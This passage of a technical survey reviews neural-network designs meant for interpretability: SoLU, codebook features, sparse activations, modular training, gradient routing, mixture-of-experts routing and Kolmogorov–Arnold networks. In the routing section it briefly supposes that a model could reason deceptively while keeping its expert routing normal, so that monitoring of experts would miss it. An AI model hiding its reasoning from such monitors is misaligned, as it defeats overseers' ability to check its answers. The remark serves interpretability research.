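In most language models of the early 2020s, each neuron turned its weighted sum x into an activation without regard to the other neurons. The usual function, GeLU, is roughly x times an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced that curve with a softmax, the operation that turns attention scores into shares:

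SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the list of weighted sums for a whole layer. Each neuron multiplies its sum by its share, so neurons with large sums suppress the rest. This was meant to discourage features from spreading over several neurons.

Suppose a layer has eight neurons and a feature has strength 4, measured as the length of the list of sums. The feature can use one neuron or spread evenly over four:

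| Where the feature is | Weighted sums | After SoLU | After SoLU and normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| On one neuron | 4 on one, 0 on seven | 3.5 on one, 0 on seven | 2.6 on one, −0.4 on seven |
| Spread over four | 2 on four, 0 on four | 0.44 on four, 0 on four | 1 on four, −1 on four |

SoLU preserves most of the first feature but cuts the second to less than a quarter of its strength. Training therefore tends to give an important feature its own neuron.

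With SoLU alone, models performed like ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller, and the penalty was greater for larger models. Elhage and colleagues then added a layer normalisation, which subtracts the average activation and divides by the spread. With this addition, models from 10 million to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models of 0.95 to 1.05 times their size. Losses ranged from 1.6 to 3 and mostly differed by no more than 0.01 between SoLU and ordinary models. SoLU models seemed somewhat better at arithmetic and worse at trivia questions. Training was less than 1% slower.

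To measure legibility, some of the paper's authors rated 660 neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, they spent a minute or two looking at about 20 passages in which it fired strongly, and called it interpretable if one idea explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. In models with up to 40 layers, about 60% of SoLU neurons passed, compared with about 35% in ordinary models. A model with the extra normalisation but no SoLU came about halfway between.

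In the largest model, with 64 layers, the figures were 42% and 33%, or 25 and 20 of the 60 neurons from each model. That difference could easily be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated ideas, which take longer than two minutes to recognise.

SoLU also let researchers understand neurons they had made little progress with before, especially in the first layer. One early neuron fired on "die" only when the word was German, and two others did the same for Dutch and Afrikaans. In the middle layers, one neuron fired on numbers only when they counted people. Late neurons often helped spell out words. One fired on "st" and raised the probability of "rag", as in "stragglers".

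### Features that went into hiding

The normalisation that restored performance also made the results harder to trust. It rescales every list of activations to the same overall magnitude, so both features in the table end up equally strong. But the researchers read the activations before that step, when the spread feature is about an eighth as strong as the other. Someone looking only for strong activations would miss it, although later layers receive it at full strength.

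To see whether this happened in practice, Elhage and colleagues compared text that activated neurons weakly and strongly, before and after normalisation. One neuron seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially for parts of the body. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description, informally and without blinding. After normalisation, weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text.

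"Softmax Linear Units" concludes that SoLU probably produces two tiers of features. Some align with neurons and become easier to read, while others are hidden in small activations and become harder to study than in an ordinary model. The paper still considers this an improvement, and it treats the recovery in performance after normalisation was added as circumstantial evidence for superposition. But normalisation can also make a network easier to train, which was the original reason for adding it, and this might explain the recovery instead.

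The researchers later became more pessimistic about the rating method. Raters had seen only passages that strongly activated each neuron, and further experiments suggested that a neuron with one meaning when it fires strongly may well have others when it fires weakly. This is especially likely when the network is designed to give strong activations a single clear meaning. The 60% figure is therefore an upper limit on how many neurons the raters had fully explained, though a slower inspection might have found meanings they missed.

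Anthropic then moved to interpreting models after training. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. An April 2026 survey by Zhang and colleagues still presented such autoencoders as the principled answer to polysemantic neurons. Cammarata's argument that ordinary neurons are mostly readable challenges both approaches.

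### A vocabulary of codes

SoLU discourages overlap but still allows it. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) imposes a stricter constraint by limiting each part of the network to a fixed vocabulary of vectors called codes. Each part computes its output as usual, but the network then replaces that output with the sum of the k codes closest to it in direction. Codes are either on or off, so the network cannot store information in how strongly a code is on.

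This restriction is very tight. If k is 1 and there are 10,000 codes, the choice of code carries about 13 bits, while an output of 128 numbers stored at only 4 bits each would carry 512 bits.

Tamkin and colleagues inserted the codebooks into trained networks, then continued training on the ordinary prediction loss plus a penalty for the distance between each output and its replacement. Training only the codes, with the rest of the network frozen, worked much worse. Because the rest of the network had to adapt to the codes, the method counts as legible design rather than post hoc interpretation.

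Their first test used an artificial language with 100 states, each written as a two-digit number and followed by one of ten permitted states. The network had only 128 neurons in each MLP layer, yet its codes included one for each state and hundreds for particular digits in particular states. When a code fired, it indicated the right state 97.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.5% for the best single neuron. Replacing the codes for one state with those for another made the network predict as if it were in the second state.

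But this model, with one code at a time in both attention and MLP layers, followed the rules in only 64% of the transitions it generated, compared with 97% for the original network. Allowing 128 codes at a time raised the figure to 96%, but a person would then have to read 128 codes at every point instead of one.

Tamkin and colleagues also fitted codebooks to the attention heads of two real language models, with eight codes active per head:

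| Model | Loss | Next token predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Children's stories, 21 million parameters, no codebooks | 1.57 | 59.3% |
| The same model with codebooks | 1.66 | 57.9% |
| Wikipedia, 410 million parameters, no codebooks | 2.41 | 50.5% |
| The same model with codebooks | 2.74 | 46.7% |
| Wikipedia, 160 million parameters, no codebooks | 2.72 | 46.8% |

The larger codebook model performed about as well as an ordinary model two-fifths of its size. With 64 codes per head, its loss improved to 2.55. Putting codebooks on the MLP layers instead, with 100 codes active at a time, gave a loss of 3.03.

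Individual codes responded to names starting with "B", months of the year, fights and football. Codes also identified simple patterns, such as years beginning with 2, with more than 30% higher precision than neurons on average. That comparison favours codes because Tamkin and colleagues first chose codes that looked interpretable and then searched for a neuron to match each one.

The steering results are stronger evidence because they show that the codes affect what the model writes. Switching on the codes for fire raised the share of stories that mentioned it from 2.5% to 100%. For football in the Wikipedia model, the share rose from 7.5% to 95%. However, topics are among the easiest things to steer, and nobody has shown that the method works at the scale of current models. The survey of legible designs by Gao and colleagues lists scale as an open question.

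### Sparse activations for speed

Most recent work on activation sparsity has been about efficiency. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) induced as much sparsity as possible in Google's Gemma 3 models while keeping at least 99% of their accuracy. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, by researchers at Sakana AI and Nvidia, instead trains models of 0.5 to 2 billion parameters to use few neurons from the start.

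In these models, each neuron multiplies two numbers, a gate and a value. If the gate is zero, the chip can skip the neuron's other calculations. The researchers used ReLU for the gate, because it produces exact zeros, and added a training penalty proportional to the average size of the activations. Here are the results for a model of 1.5 billion parameters with 5,632 neurons in each layer:

| Gate | Active neurons per layer | Loss | Average benchmark score |
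|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU, a smooth function common in current models | 5,632 | 2.240 | 47.1% |
| ReLU | 911 | 2.255 | 46.4% |
| ReLU with the penalty | 29 | 2.297 | 46.2% |

With the custom kernels, the sparsest of the three models is about 18% faster at inference and about 12% faster in training than the ReLU model without the penalty, but its loss is 1.9% higher. Under the power law used earlier, with α = 0.3, matching the ReLU model's loss would take 1.06 times the compute, or 1.12 times if the loss floor is 1.0, which would cancel between half and all of the gain in training speed. The gain in inference speed is more secure. Both gains were larger at 2 billion parameters.

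The speedup is modest for a network that leaves 99.5% of its neurons off, partly because the chip has to compute every gate to determine which neurons to skip. More than 30% of the neurons in this model died during training. Nudging their weights back towards random starting values after each step revived almost all of them without making the model worse.

These experiments measured speed, energy use and accuracy, and they give little evidence about what any neuron means. They do show that the fewest neurons fire on fragments of web links and contractions, such as "doesn", after which the next token is easy to guess. Many more fire on informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde", and on the first few tokens of a text.

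Sparse activations probably improve legibility in one way, by leaving fewer neurons to examine. With 29 active neurons in each of 28 layers, a person explaining one token would have about 800 neurons to consider. In inneratom-ai's survey of ordinary models, a nearly complete account took at least 14,000 neurons, even in a model with 270 million parameters. The comparison is rough because the first figure comes from training and the second from removing weak activations afterwards. Each of the 800 neurons also still connects to all 2,048 channels through three lists of weights, which makes about five million connections in total. Leo Gao gave this problem as his reason for making weights sparse, and his group's models combine sparse weights with only mild activation sparsity.

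### Cutting a network into clusters

Modules address connections more directly. If a network consists of groups that barely interact, a person can study one group at a time. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, measured how close ordinary networks come to this. They treated the network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and the absolute size of each weight as the strength of a link. An algorithm then divides the graph into clusters that make this sum, the normalised cut, as small as possible:

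sum over clusters of (strength of links leaving the cluster ÷ total strength of links at its nodes)

A link inside a cluster counts twice in the denominator, once for each end.

The toy model that closes brackets divides perfectly into two groups. The round and square neurons share one pair of channels, the digit neuron uses another pair, and no links run between the groups, so the normalised cut is 0. Adding the round neuron's extra weight of 2 on the digit channel links the two groups. If the digit neuron reads with weight 2 and writes with weight 1, the links at the first group's nodes total 14 and those at the second group's total 8, so the cut rises to 2/14 + 2/8 ≈ 0.39. The best cut would be larger still if the network had no separate groups.

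Filan and colleagues found that trained networks were usually more clusterable than untrained ones, and often more clusterable than random networks with the same distribution of weights. Clusterability therefore depends on how the weights are arranged as well as on their sizes. The researchers also trained simple networks to have a smaller cut (weaker connections between clusters) and lost little accuracy.

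### Training for separation

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, borrowed an idea from the brain, where long connections are costly. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, gives each neuron a position in space and minimises

prediction loss + λ × sum of (size of each weight × length of its connection)

where λ sets the importance of short wiring. A weight of 0.5 across four units of distance costs as much as a weight of 2 across one unit. The penalty can shrink a long connection but can't move a neuron, so the method also swaps neurons within a layer when that shortens the total wiring.

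A network trained with the short-wiring method to compute two unrelated formulas separated into two parts, visible in a drawing of the network. The method also revealed structure in networks that learned simple classification and arithmetic. These networks are small enough to draw in full, and their tasks had clear structure. These results give no useful estimate of how much performance a large language model would lose with short wiring, since its tasks may not divide so neatly.

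Golechha and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, penalised connections between clusters directly. They measured the share of the squared weights that lies inside clusters and trained the network to increase it. In the altered toy model, the squared weights inside the two groups add up to 15 and the squared weight between them is 4, so the share is 15/19, or 79%. Weights spread evenly over a network with four equal clusters would give 25%.

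The clusters in pretrained models were heavily entangled. Image classifiers trained with the penalty used smaller, less overlapping circuits for each category. The experiments also covered language models and small transformers that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. These results are encouraging, but Drori's experiments on pruning later called into question the use of smaller circuits as evidence.

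In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) lets the developer decide which examples may change which parts of the network. The network makes its prediction as usual, but a mask then blocks or scales the corrections as they pass back through it. Training still minimises the ordinary loss. In the toy model, a developer could let numerals update only the digit neuron, so they would never give the round neuron its second meaning.

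Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress and rebuild images of handwritten digits. They sent the digits 0 to 4 to one half of its compressed code and 5 to 9 to the other, so each half came to hold the information about its own digits. In a language model, they reserved one channel of the residual stream for the word "California", and turning that channel up made the model write about California. This routing worked even when they labelled only some of the relevant data. Much of the method's appeal is that a part might be deleted along with whatever it has learned.

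Routing restricts what the network can learn from the chosen examples, so the loss in performance probably depends on how much data the developer routes and how small the target region is. Reserving a single channel for one word should have little effect on performance. Dividing a whole model by subject would be harder, since most subjects share grammar, arithmetic and general knowledge.

### Modules without names

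A recurring objection is that a module can be separate in the graph without having a meaning that a person can name. Gao and colleagues caution in their survey that structure does not guarantee meaning, and this applies to modules too. A cluster might handle an odd mixture of rare words and punctuation because that division keeps its links short. A concept that people care about, such as deception, might be spread across several clusters.

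Measures of modularity can also mislead when training optimises them. In the altered toy model, suppose the digit channel carried 10 instead of 1 for a numeral. A weight of 0.2 would then affect the round neuron as much as the old weight of 2 did, but the share of squared weights inside clusters would rise from 79% to over 99%. The network would look almost perfectly modular but would still confuse numerals with brackets. SoLU's hidden features show the same failure in a real model, where training satisfied the constraint but the overlap moved somewhere the researchers weren't looking.

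I think the objection is right about clusters found or encouraged by penalties alone, but it doesn't make separation useless. 

If a module connects to the rest of the network through only a few links, a researcher can record everything that passes through them and test the module in isolation, even if no one has a name for what the module does. This requires measuring the signals on those links as well as the weights.

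Gradient routing avoids part of the problem because the developer chooses a module's name before training. But the name describes the data that trained the module and gives little information about how the module works. As with predefined concepts, the method is limited to categories that someone thought to label.

Wiring costs and cluster penalties remain mostly research tools for small networks. Weight sparsity also separates neurons, and researchers now often use it instead. The most common modular design in large language models is the mixture of experts. Developers adopted it mainly to save computation, so, as with other modules, a person may not be able to name what each expert does.

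## Mixture-of-experts models and what the experts specialise in

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single bank of neurons in each layer with many smaller banks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each token. This saves compute, whereas weight sparsity multiplies the compute a model needs. If the experts also turned out to be readable, legibility would not reduce performance.

### How the router chooses

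The router is a small matrix. It multiplies the residual stream at a token and gives each expert a score, and a softmax turns the scores into shares that sum to 1. The model runs the k experts with the largest shares and ignores the rest:

output = sum over the k chosen experts of (share × expert's output)

Suppose a layer has four experts, k is 2 and the scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1. The shares are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so the output is 0.64 times expert 1's result plus 0.24 times expert 2's. Some versions rescale the two shares to sum to 1, which makes them 0.73 and 0.27. Some models also have shared experts, which run on every token.

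Training can easily send nearly every token to the same few experts, leaving the others useless. Developers therefore add a load-balancing loss. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, write it as

number of experts × sum over experts of (f × P)

where f is the fraction of tokens on which an expert runs and P is its average share. If all four experts in the example are equally busy, f is 0.5 and P is 0.25 for each, and the loss is 2. If experts 1 and 2 run on every token with average shares of 0.5, the loss is 4.

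This loss spreads tokens evenly across the experts, but it doesn't encourage each expert's tokens to have anything in common. In their survey of legible designs, Gao and colleagues make the same point about standard routing, which developers usually tune to balance the load rather than to group tokens by meaning.

### Active and total parameters

Take a residual stream of 512 channels and 16 experts with 1,024 neurons each. Every neuron has a reading weight and a writing weight for every channel, so an expert has 2 × 512 × 1,024 ≈ 1.05 million weights. If two experts run on each token, the layer does about as much arithmetic as a dense layer with 2,048 neurons:

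| Layer | Neurons | Weights stored | Weights used per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2,048 | 2.1 million | 2.1 million |
| 16 experts, 2 active | 16,384 | 16.8 million | 2.1 million |

The router adds 512 × 16 = 8,192 weights, which increases the arithmetic by 0.4%. The mixture has eight times as many weights for storing what it learns, with almost the same compute.

Wang, Bhagia and Min trained a mixture-of-experts model and a dense model, each with about 1 billion active parameters, on 130 billion tokens. The mixture had 14 billion parameters in total, with 128 experts per layer and eight active. At equal compute, it beat the dense model on all five groups of benchmarks, scoring 37.5% against 33.0% on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and 5.2% against 2.7% on GSM8K (school maths problems). But it needs more memory, because the hardware has to hold all 14 billion parameters even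 though most are idle at any moment.

A mixture of experts is activation-sparse in large blocks, because whole experts are idle, but it is still weight-dense. Each neuron in a running expert reads from and writes to all 512 channels, so a circuit that passes through an expert can be as tangled as one in a dense layer. To avoid this, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed making the experts weight-sparse too.

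### Subjects, parts of speech or small tasks

Researchers disagree about whether the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, which are separate banks of neurons, specialise in subjects such as biology or law. Both sides cite the paper that introduced OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) cites it as evidence that experts cover broad subjects, while Wang, Bhagia and Min cite it as evidence that experts respond to surface patterns.

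A test by Wang, Bhagia and Min supports the view that experts specialise in surface patterns of text rather than subjects. They recorded how an ordinary mixture-of-experts model routed the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents, then sorted the tokens into 32 clusters with similar routing. An AI system's descriptions of the clusters included "prepositions", "proper names" and "definite articles". Tokens from a single document ended up in many different clusters. When the researchers kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject, scores fell by about 10 points, which is hard to explain if each subject has its own experts.

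Herbst and colleagues argue that both views are too coarse, and that experts perform narrow tasks. They labelled every expert in 14 layers of three open models. For each one, they found the 20 passages where its output, multiplied by its share, changed the residual stream most, and a language model wrote a one-sentence description. Here are some of the results:

| Model and layer | What activates the expert | What it promotes |
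|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 1 | Chemical endings such as "amine" | The next piece of a rare chemical term |
| ERNIE-4.5, layer 15 | "and" in phrases like "boots and the like" | "like", "alike" |
| OLMoE, layer 4 | Patents and legal documents | "patents", "inventor" |
| OLMoE, layer 15 | Formatting commands in LaTeX, a typesetting language | Closing brackets |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, layer 44 | Administrative geography of Iran | Place names |

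Only the legal and Iranian experts look like subject specialists, and the Iranian one has a remarkably small subject.

A second language model then judged whether each description fitted 20 other examples, ten where the expert was active and ten where it was not. Most descriptions got an F1 score above 0.8, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. Answering yes every time would score 0.67, so 0.8 is less impressive than it sounds. Qwen3-30B-A3B had the highest average, often above 0.9.

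To test whether the experts influence the output, Herbst and colleagues generated sentences that should each activate a particular expert and have it promote a particular word. They tested 30 experts in OLMoE with 20 sentences each. In most cases the expert was the largest contributor to the word, or among the eight largest in its layer. But OLMoE runs exactly eight experts per token, so a place in the top eight shows little more than that the router picked the expert and the expert promoted the word. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time, compared with 87.5% if it picked eight of the 64 at random. The router consistently picked the expert on its own sentences, which is better evidence for the descriptions. They predict when an expert runs, but are less informative about how much it affects the output.

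Herbst and colleagues also grouped the vocabulary into as few as 10 broad clusters and as many as 5,000 narrow ones, and measured how much the words each expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. In OLMoE's late layers, the difference was much larger with narrow clusters, which they take as evidence that experts specialise in narrow tasks. But finer categories tend to raise this measure anyway, so some of the increase would probably appear even if the experts covered broad subjects.

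### The standing committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, looked for experts that the router prefers regardless of subject. They sorted MMLU's 57 subjects into nine fields, such as physics, humanities, and business and law, and averaged each expert's share over the questions in each field. In OLMoE, the top eight experts were nearly the same for every field. For each pair of fields, they divided the number of experts on both lists by the number on either list, and the result averaged 0.87. Two random lists of eight from 64 would typically have one expert in common, which gives 0.07.

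They call the experts that rank high and steadily across fields a standing committee. These are the committees in one layer of each model:

| Model | Layer | Committee | Its share of routing weight | Share if all experts were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 19 | 4 of 64 experts | 70.5% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 33 | 5 of 128 | 67.0% | 3.9% |
| OLMoE | 8 | 2 of 64 | 29.7% | 3.1% |

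DeepSeek-V2-Lite also has two shared experts, which its developers added to handle common knowledge so that the others could specialise, but a committee still formed. The model sent words such as "Which", "Suppose" and "the" to committee members in several fields, while it spread chemical symbols and financial jargon over many experts.

Wang, Xu and colleagues then switched off the committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Correct answers on MMLU fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and the share of questions the model left unanswered rose from 3% to more than a third. Guessing among four options would get 25% right, so the damage went well beyond missing subject knowledge. But the researchers did not compare this with switching off a random group of other experts, or a group that runs equally often, so the result doesn't show whether losing other experts would do as much damage.

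The method is also biased towards finding a committee. By default, Wang, Xu and colleagues measure routing only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice questions tend to end the same way whether they are about law or chemistry, so their last tokens may well be routed to the same experts.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. An expert that closes LaTeX brackets runs on few tokens, and probably never on the last token of a question, so an average over exam questions would miss it. Conversely, Herbst and colleagues describe an expert by the 20 passages where it has the largest effect, so they could give a narrow label to an expert that does routine grammatical work everywhere else. Raters of SoLU neurons had the same problem when they looked only at strong activations. Ordinary mixture-of-experts models probably contain a few experts with general functions and many with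 narrow, unusual ones, and few experts correspond to an academic subject.

### Overlap inside the experts

Even if an expert has no subject we can name, it might be easier to interpret if fewer of its features overlapped. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) tested this in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* by adding a router to the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. Each expert the router chooses compresses the list of features into its own small set of numbers, then reconstructs the list. The network adds these reconstructions, weighted by the share the router gives each expert.

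Features in different experts share no dimensions, so they cannot interfere with each other. Given 20 features, a dense network with six dimensions represented ten, any of which could overlap with any other. A network of three experts with two dimensions each represented eight, and only features in the same expert overlapped.

The researchers then used 100 features and compared a dense network of 20 dimensions with mixtures that split those dimensions into 4 experts of five, 10 of two, or 20 of one. The dense network held the most features per dimension, and the figure fell as the number of experts rose. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the number of experts, because the mixtures also ran one, two and five experts at a time, respectively, and the formula for features per dimension divides by the number running. If the router's shares sum to 1, as one of the paper's two descriptions of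 them implies, this division alone would lower the figure.

Chaudhari and colleagues write in their abstract that mixtures may be more interpretable "without sacrificing performance", but in this experiment the dense network had the lower error at every level of sparsity. The gap shrank as the number of experts grew. The networks were equal in total size, so the dense one used all 20 dimensions on every input while the mixture of four experts used only five. When they instead kept the size of the active expert fixed and added more experts, the error fell. A mixture therefore compares less favourably with a dense model that has the same total parameters than with one that has the same active parameters.

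Less overlap also depends on conditions that a real model may not meet:

- Some features have to matter more than others. When all were equally important, every expert put all its features in superposition.
- The router's starting point matters. If an expert began with a set of features assigned to it, it usually ended up representing the most important of them cleanly.
- Even then, many experts had no clean feature. In networks with ten experts, 335 of 1,000 experts had none when the router began with assigned features, and 461 of 1,000 had none with an ordinary random start.

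Chaudhari and colleagues also describe a mixture with no overlap, which has a separate expert for every combination of features that can occur together. With 100 features and three active at a time, it would need 161,700 experts.

Herbst and colleagues studied real language models by training simple classifiers to detect 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a piece of code, from the activations of a few neurons. If one neuron is enough to detect a concept, the concept is not spread over many. Across 12 models, classifiers using one neuron from an expert did much better than those using one neuron from a dense model with the same number of active parameters. OLMoE, with 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters active, also beat a dense model from the same family with all 7 billion active. Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts, did worse than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs a sixteenth, though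 the two models differ in many other ways.

The router gives the experts an advantage in this test. In the toy model that closes brackets, the altered round neuron fires on both round brackets and numerals. If a router sent all numerals to another expert, the neuron would fire only on round brackets, and the classifier would score it as clean. That is partly fair, because the neuron's response to numerals would never affect the output. But Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it, then reported the best expert. A concept spread over five experts could still get a nearly perfect score, because the examples sent to the other four would not count as misses.

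### Experts built to be read

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, built on the fact that a mixture is mathematically the same as one very wide layer in which most neurons are off. In their earlier tests, wider layers and sparser activations had both made neurons easier to interpret. Their model, MoE-X, differs from an ordinary mixture in that its neurons use ReLU, which gives exact zeros, and its router gives higher scores to experts that will have few active neurons.

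A router is meant to avoid running every expert, so MoE-X estimates how many of each expert's neurons would be active. It treats the expert's reading weights as random draws from normal distributions and calculates the mean and spread of a neuron's weighted sum for the current token. If the mean is one standard deviation below zero, each neuron has about a 16% chance of being active, so the estimate is about 325 of the expert's 2,048 neurons. If the mean is zero, the estimate is 1,024. The router picks the experts with the lowest estimates.

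Yang and colleagues tested the designs on records of chess games, because the position on the board gives a correct answer to compare neurons with. Coverage takes the neuron that best detects each property of the board and averages the F1 scores. Reconstruction measures how well the neurons together reveal the board. All the models had eight layers and about the same number of active parameters:

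| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, similar to GPT-2 | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Switch, an ordinary mixture | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| Monet, two versions | 0.210 and 0.212 | 0.312 and 0.283 | 0.528 and 0.482 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

MoE-X had the best scores on both measures without increasing loss. Most of the gain in reconstruction score came from ReLU, which on its own raised an ordinary mixture's score from 0.734 to 0.829. Adding the new router raised it only to 0.840. Coverage barely changed. With ReLU, about 166 neurons were active on each token, compared with about 4,091 without it.

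Two features of the test favour the mixtures. Their eight experts give them four times as many neurons as the dense model, so there are more candidates when coverage is scored on the best neuron. MoE-X also started from the weights of a dense model, which may have lowered its loss.

On ordinary text, MoE-X predicted the next token better than GPT-2, but the small MoE-X had 180 million active parameters and the small GPT-2 had only 124 million. An ordinary mixture of the same size is a fairer baseline. On one collection of web text, the small MoE-X had a perplexity (e raised to the loss) of 19.4, against 18.4 for the ordinary mixture, which is about 2% more loss. The medium MoE-X did better than its counterpart, 14.8 against 15.4. MoE-X therefore shows no consistent penalty, at least below a billion active parameters. In a test of automatic descriptions, MoE-X's neurons matched those of a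 sparse autoencoder, and the medium model's did better.

Monet, a design by Jungwoo Park and colleagues, is meant to have roughly as many experts as features, so that each expert could be narrow enough to have one meaning. It builds hundreds of thousands of experts per layer by combining parts. For example, 500 first halves and 500 second halves would make 250,000 experts from 1,000 stored pieces. In the chess test, both versions of Monet had a slightly lower loss than the dense baseline but were less interpretable. Yang and colleagues suspect that combining halves ties the experts' scores together and keeps the experts from working independently. However, Yang and colleagues were promoting a competing design, and Monet's experts may suit language better than chess.

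In EMO, Wang, Bhagia and Min left the experts unchanged and instead altered the routing rule during training, so that the router must select experts for all of a document's tokens from the same pool. The pool contains the experts with the highest average share over the document, and its size varies at random from 8 experts to all 127 available to the router. The method uses no subject labels. Load balancing initially worked against this rule, because balancing over a few documents at a time spreads each document's tokens across different experts. The researchers solved this by balancing over many documents at once.

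EMO's routing clusters had descriptions such as "health, medical & wellness" and "US politics & elections". This follows partly from the rule, which forces neighbouring tokens to use the same experts. But different articles about medicine also tended to use the same pool, which the rule doesn't require. When Wang, Bhagia and Min compared expert use across 24 subjects labelled by people, most pairs of subjects had a similarity above 0.6 in the ordinary mixture and below 0.4 in EMO. With a quarter of the experts kept for each subject, EMO lost about 1 point, compared with 10 for the ordinary mixture.

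| Trained on 1 trillion tokens | Ordinary mixture | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 42.4% | 42.8% |
| Nine multiple-choice benchmarks | 63.9% | 63.1% |
| Five text-generation benchmarks | 59.7% | 57.9% |
| GSM8K | 13.9% | 12.0% |

Wang, Bhagia and Min describe EMO as matching the ordinary mixture, which is roughly true, although it scores up to 2 points lower on most of the tests. In the smaller runs with 130 billion tokens, it still beat the dense model on every benchmark group. EMO is the best evidence that a language model can have modules with recognisable subjects with very little loss in performance. But these results concern which experts run, and an expert for medicine could be as polysemantic inside as any other.

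### What a routing decision explains

Some mixture-of-experts models have both a router and experts that people can read. *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) builds on models in which a simple linear router chooses among shallow decision trees. A person can follow the rules in the chosen tree to the prediction. In a mixture-of-experts language model, each expert is a bank of densely connected neurons, and knowing which one was chosen doesn't reveal how it turns its input into its output.

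The router's choice of experts is only partly readable. The scores show which expert ranked highest, but each score is a weighted sum over every channel of the residual stream, and those channels rarely have clear meanings. The choice also contains little information. There are about 4.4 billion ways to choose eight experts from 64, so the choice carries at most about 32 bits per layer, while an output of 1,000 numbers stored at 4 bits each could carry 4,000. Most of what the experts contribute is therefore in their activations, which the list of chosen experts leaves out.

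Routing is still useful for ruling out an expert's direct contribution to a token. An expert that did not run on a token added exactly nothing to the residual stream at that point. However, it may have affected the token indirectly, by running on an earlier token whose result attention carried forward.

Wang, Bhagia and Min also suggest monitoring which experts a model uses. If a model relies heavily on creative-writing experts to answer a maths question, its answer should be examined more closely. This would require experts with recognisable subjects, as in EMO. In an ordinary mixture where a few experts take most of the routing weight on every subject, the warning would rarely be informative. A model could also reason deceptively about medicine using only its medical experts, and its routing would look normal.

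The insides of experts may be easier to interpret than this suggests. Tigges and colleagues studied readable neurons in a mixture-of-experts model and found that most of the neurons they examined had one main function. If that holds up, a router can help by reducing the number of neurons to interpret. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a person explaining one token can ignore fifteen-sixteenths of the expert neurons in each layer, though the rest are densely connected.

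## Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

In an ordinary neural network, each connection multiplies a signal by a single number. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), introduced by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), replaces each of those numbers with a curve that it learns. A person can plot every curve and can sometimes turn the whole network into a short formula. KANs have worked best on small scientific problems. In language models, they have so far been slower than ordinary networks, with little or no gain in quality.

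### What the theorem guarantees

The name comes from Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, who proved that addition and functions of one variable are enough to build any continuous function of several variables on a bounded domain. For n inputs, the formula is

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = sum over q from 1 to 2n + 1 of Φ_q( sum over p from 1 to n of φ_{q,p}(x_p) )

The formula passes each input through its own inner curve φ, adds the results, and passes the total through an outer curve Φ. For n inputs, it does this 2n + 1 times with different curves and adds the outputs, so two inputs require ten inner curves and five outer ones.

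Multiplication and division can be written using only addition and functions of one variable. The product xy equals ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2, and for positive numbers, x/y equals exp(log x − log y).

The theorem guarantees that suitable curves exist but gives no method for finding them. The curves can be jagged or even fractal, in which case training may never learn them. Liu and colleagues write that for this reason the theorem was "basically sentenced to death in machine learning".

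Their answer was to use more layers and hope for smoother curves. For example, the function

exp(sin(x₁² + x₂²) + sin(x₃² + x₄²))

has a smooth version with three layers of curves but may not have one with two. Liu and colleagues proved that if a smooth version exists, the error shrinks quickly as the curves get finer, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of inputs. But they had to assume the smooth version. That is reasonable for many formulas in physics, and the theorem gives no reason to expect it for text.

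### A curve on every connection

A KAN's nodes only add up what reaches them, and all the learning happens on the connections, or edges. Each edge applies

φ(x) = w_b × SiLU(x) + w_s × spline(x)

where SiLU is a fixed smooth function and w_b and w_s are learned weights. The spline is a sum of overlapping humps, and training sets the height of each one. If a cubic spline covers its range with G intervals, it has G + 3 humps. Each hump spans at most four neighbouring intervals, so changing its height alters only that part of the curve.

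A layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs has 4,096 edges. In an ordinary network, that means 4,096 weights. With five intervals and cubic splines, each edge of a KAN has eight heights, or 32,768 in total. Yu, Yu and Wang (2024), in *KAN or MLP*, give formulas that also count the other learned numbers and the arithmetic in the official code:

| 64-by-64 layer | Ordinary | KAN |
|---|---|---|
| Spline coefficients | 0 | 32,768 |
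| All learned numbers | 4,160 | 45,120 |
| Operations per input, without the fixed functions | 8,192 | 1.07 million |

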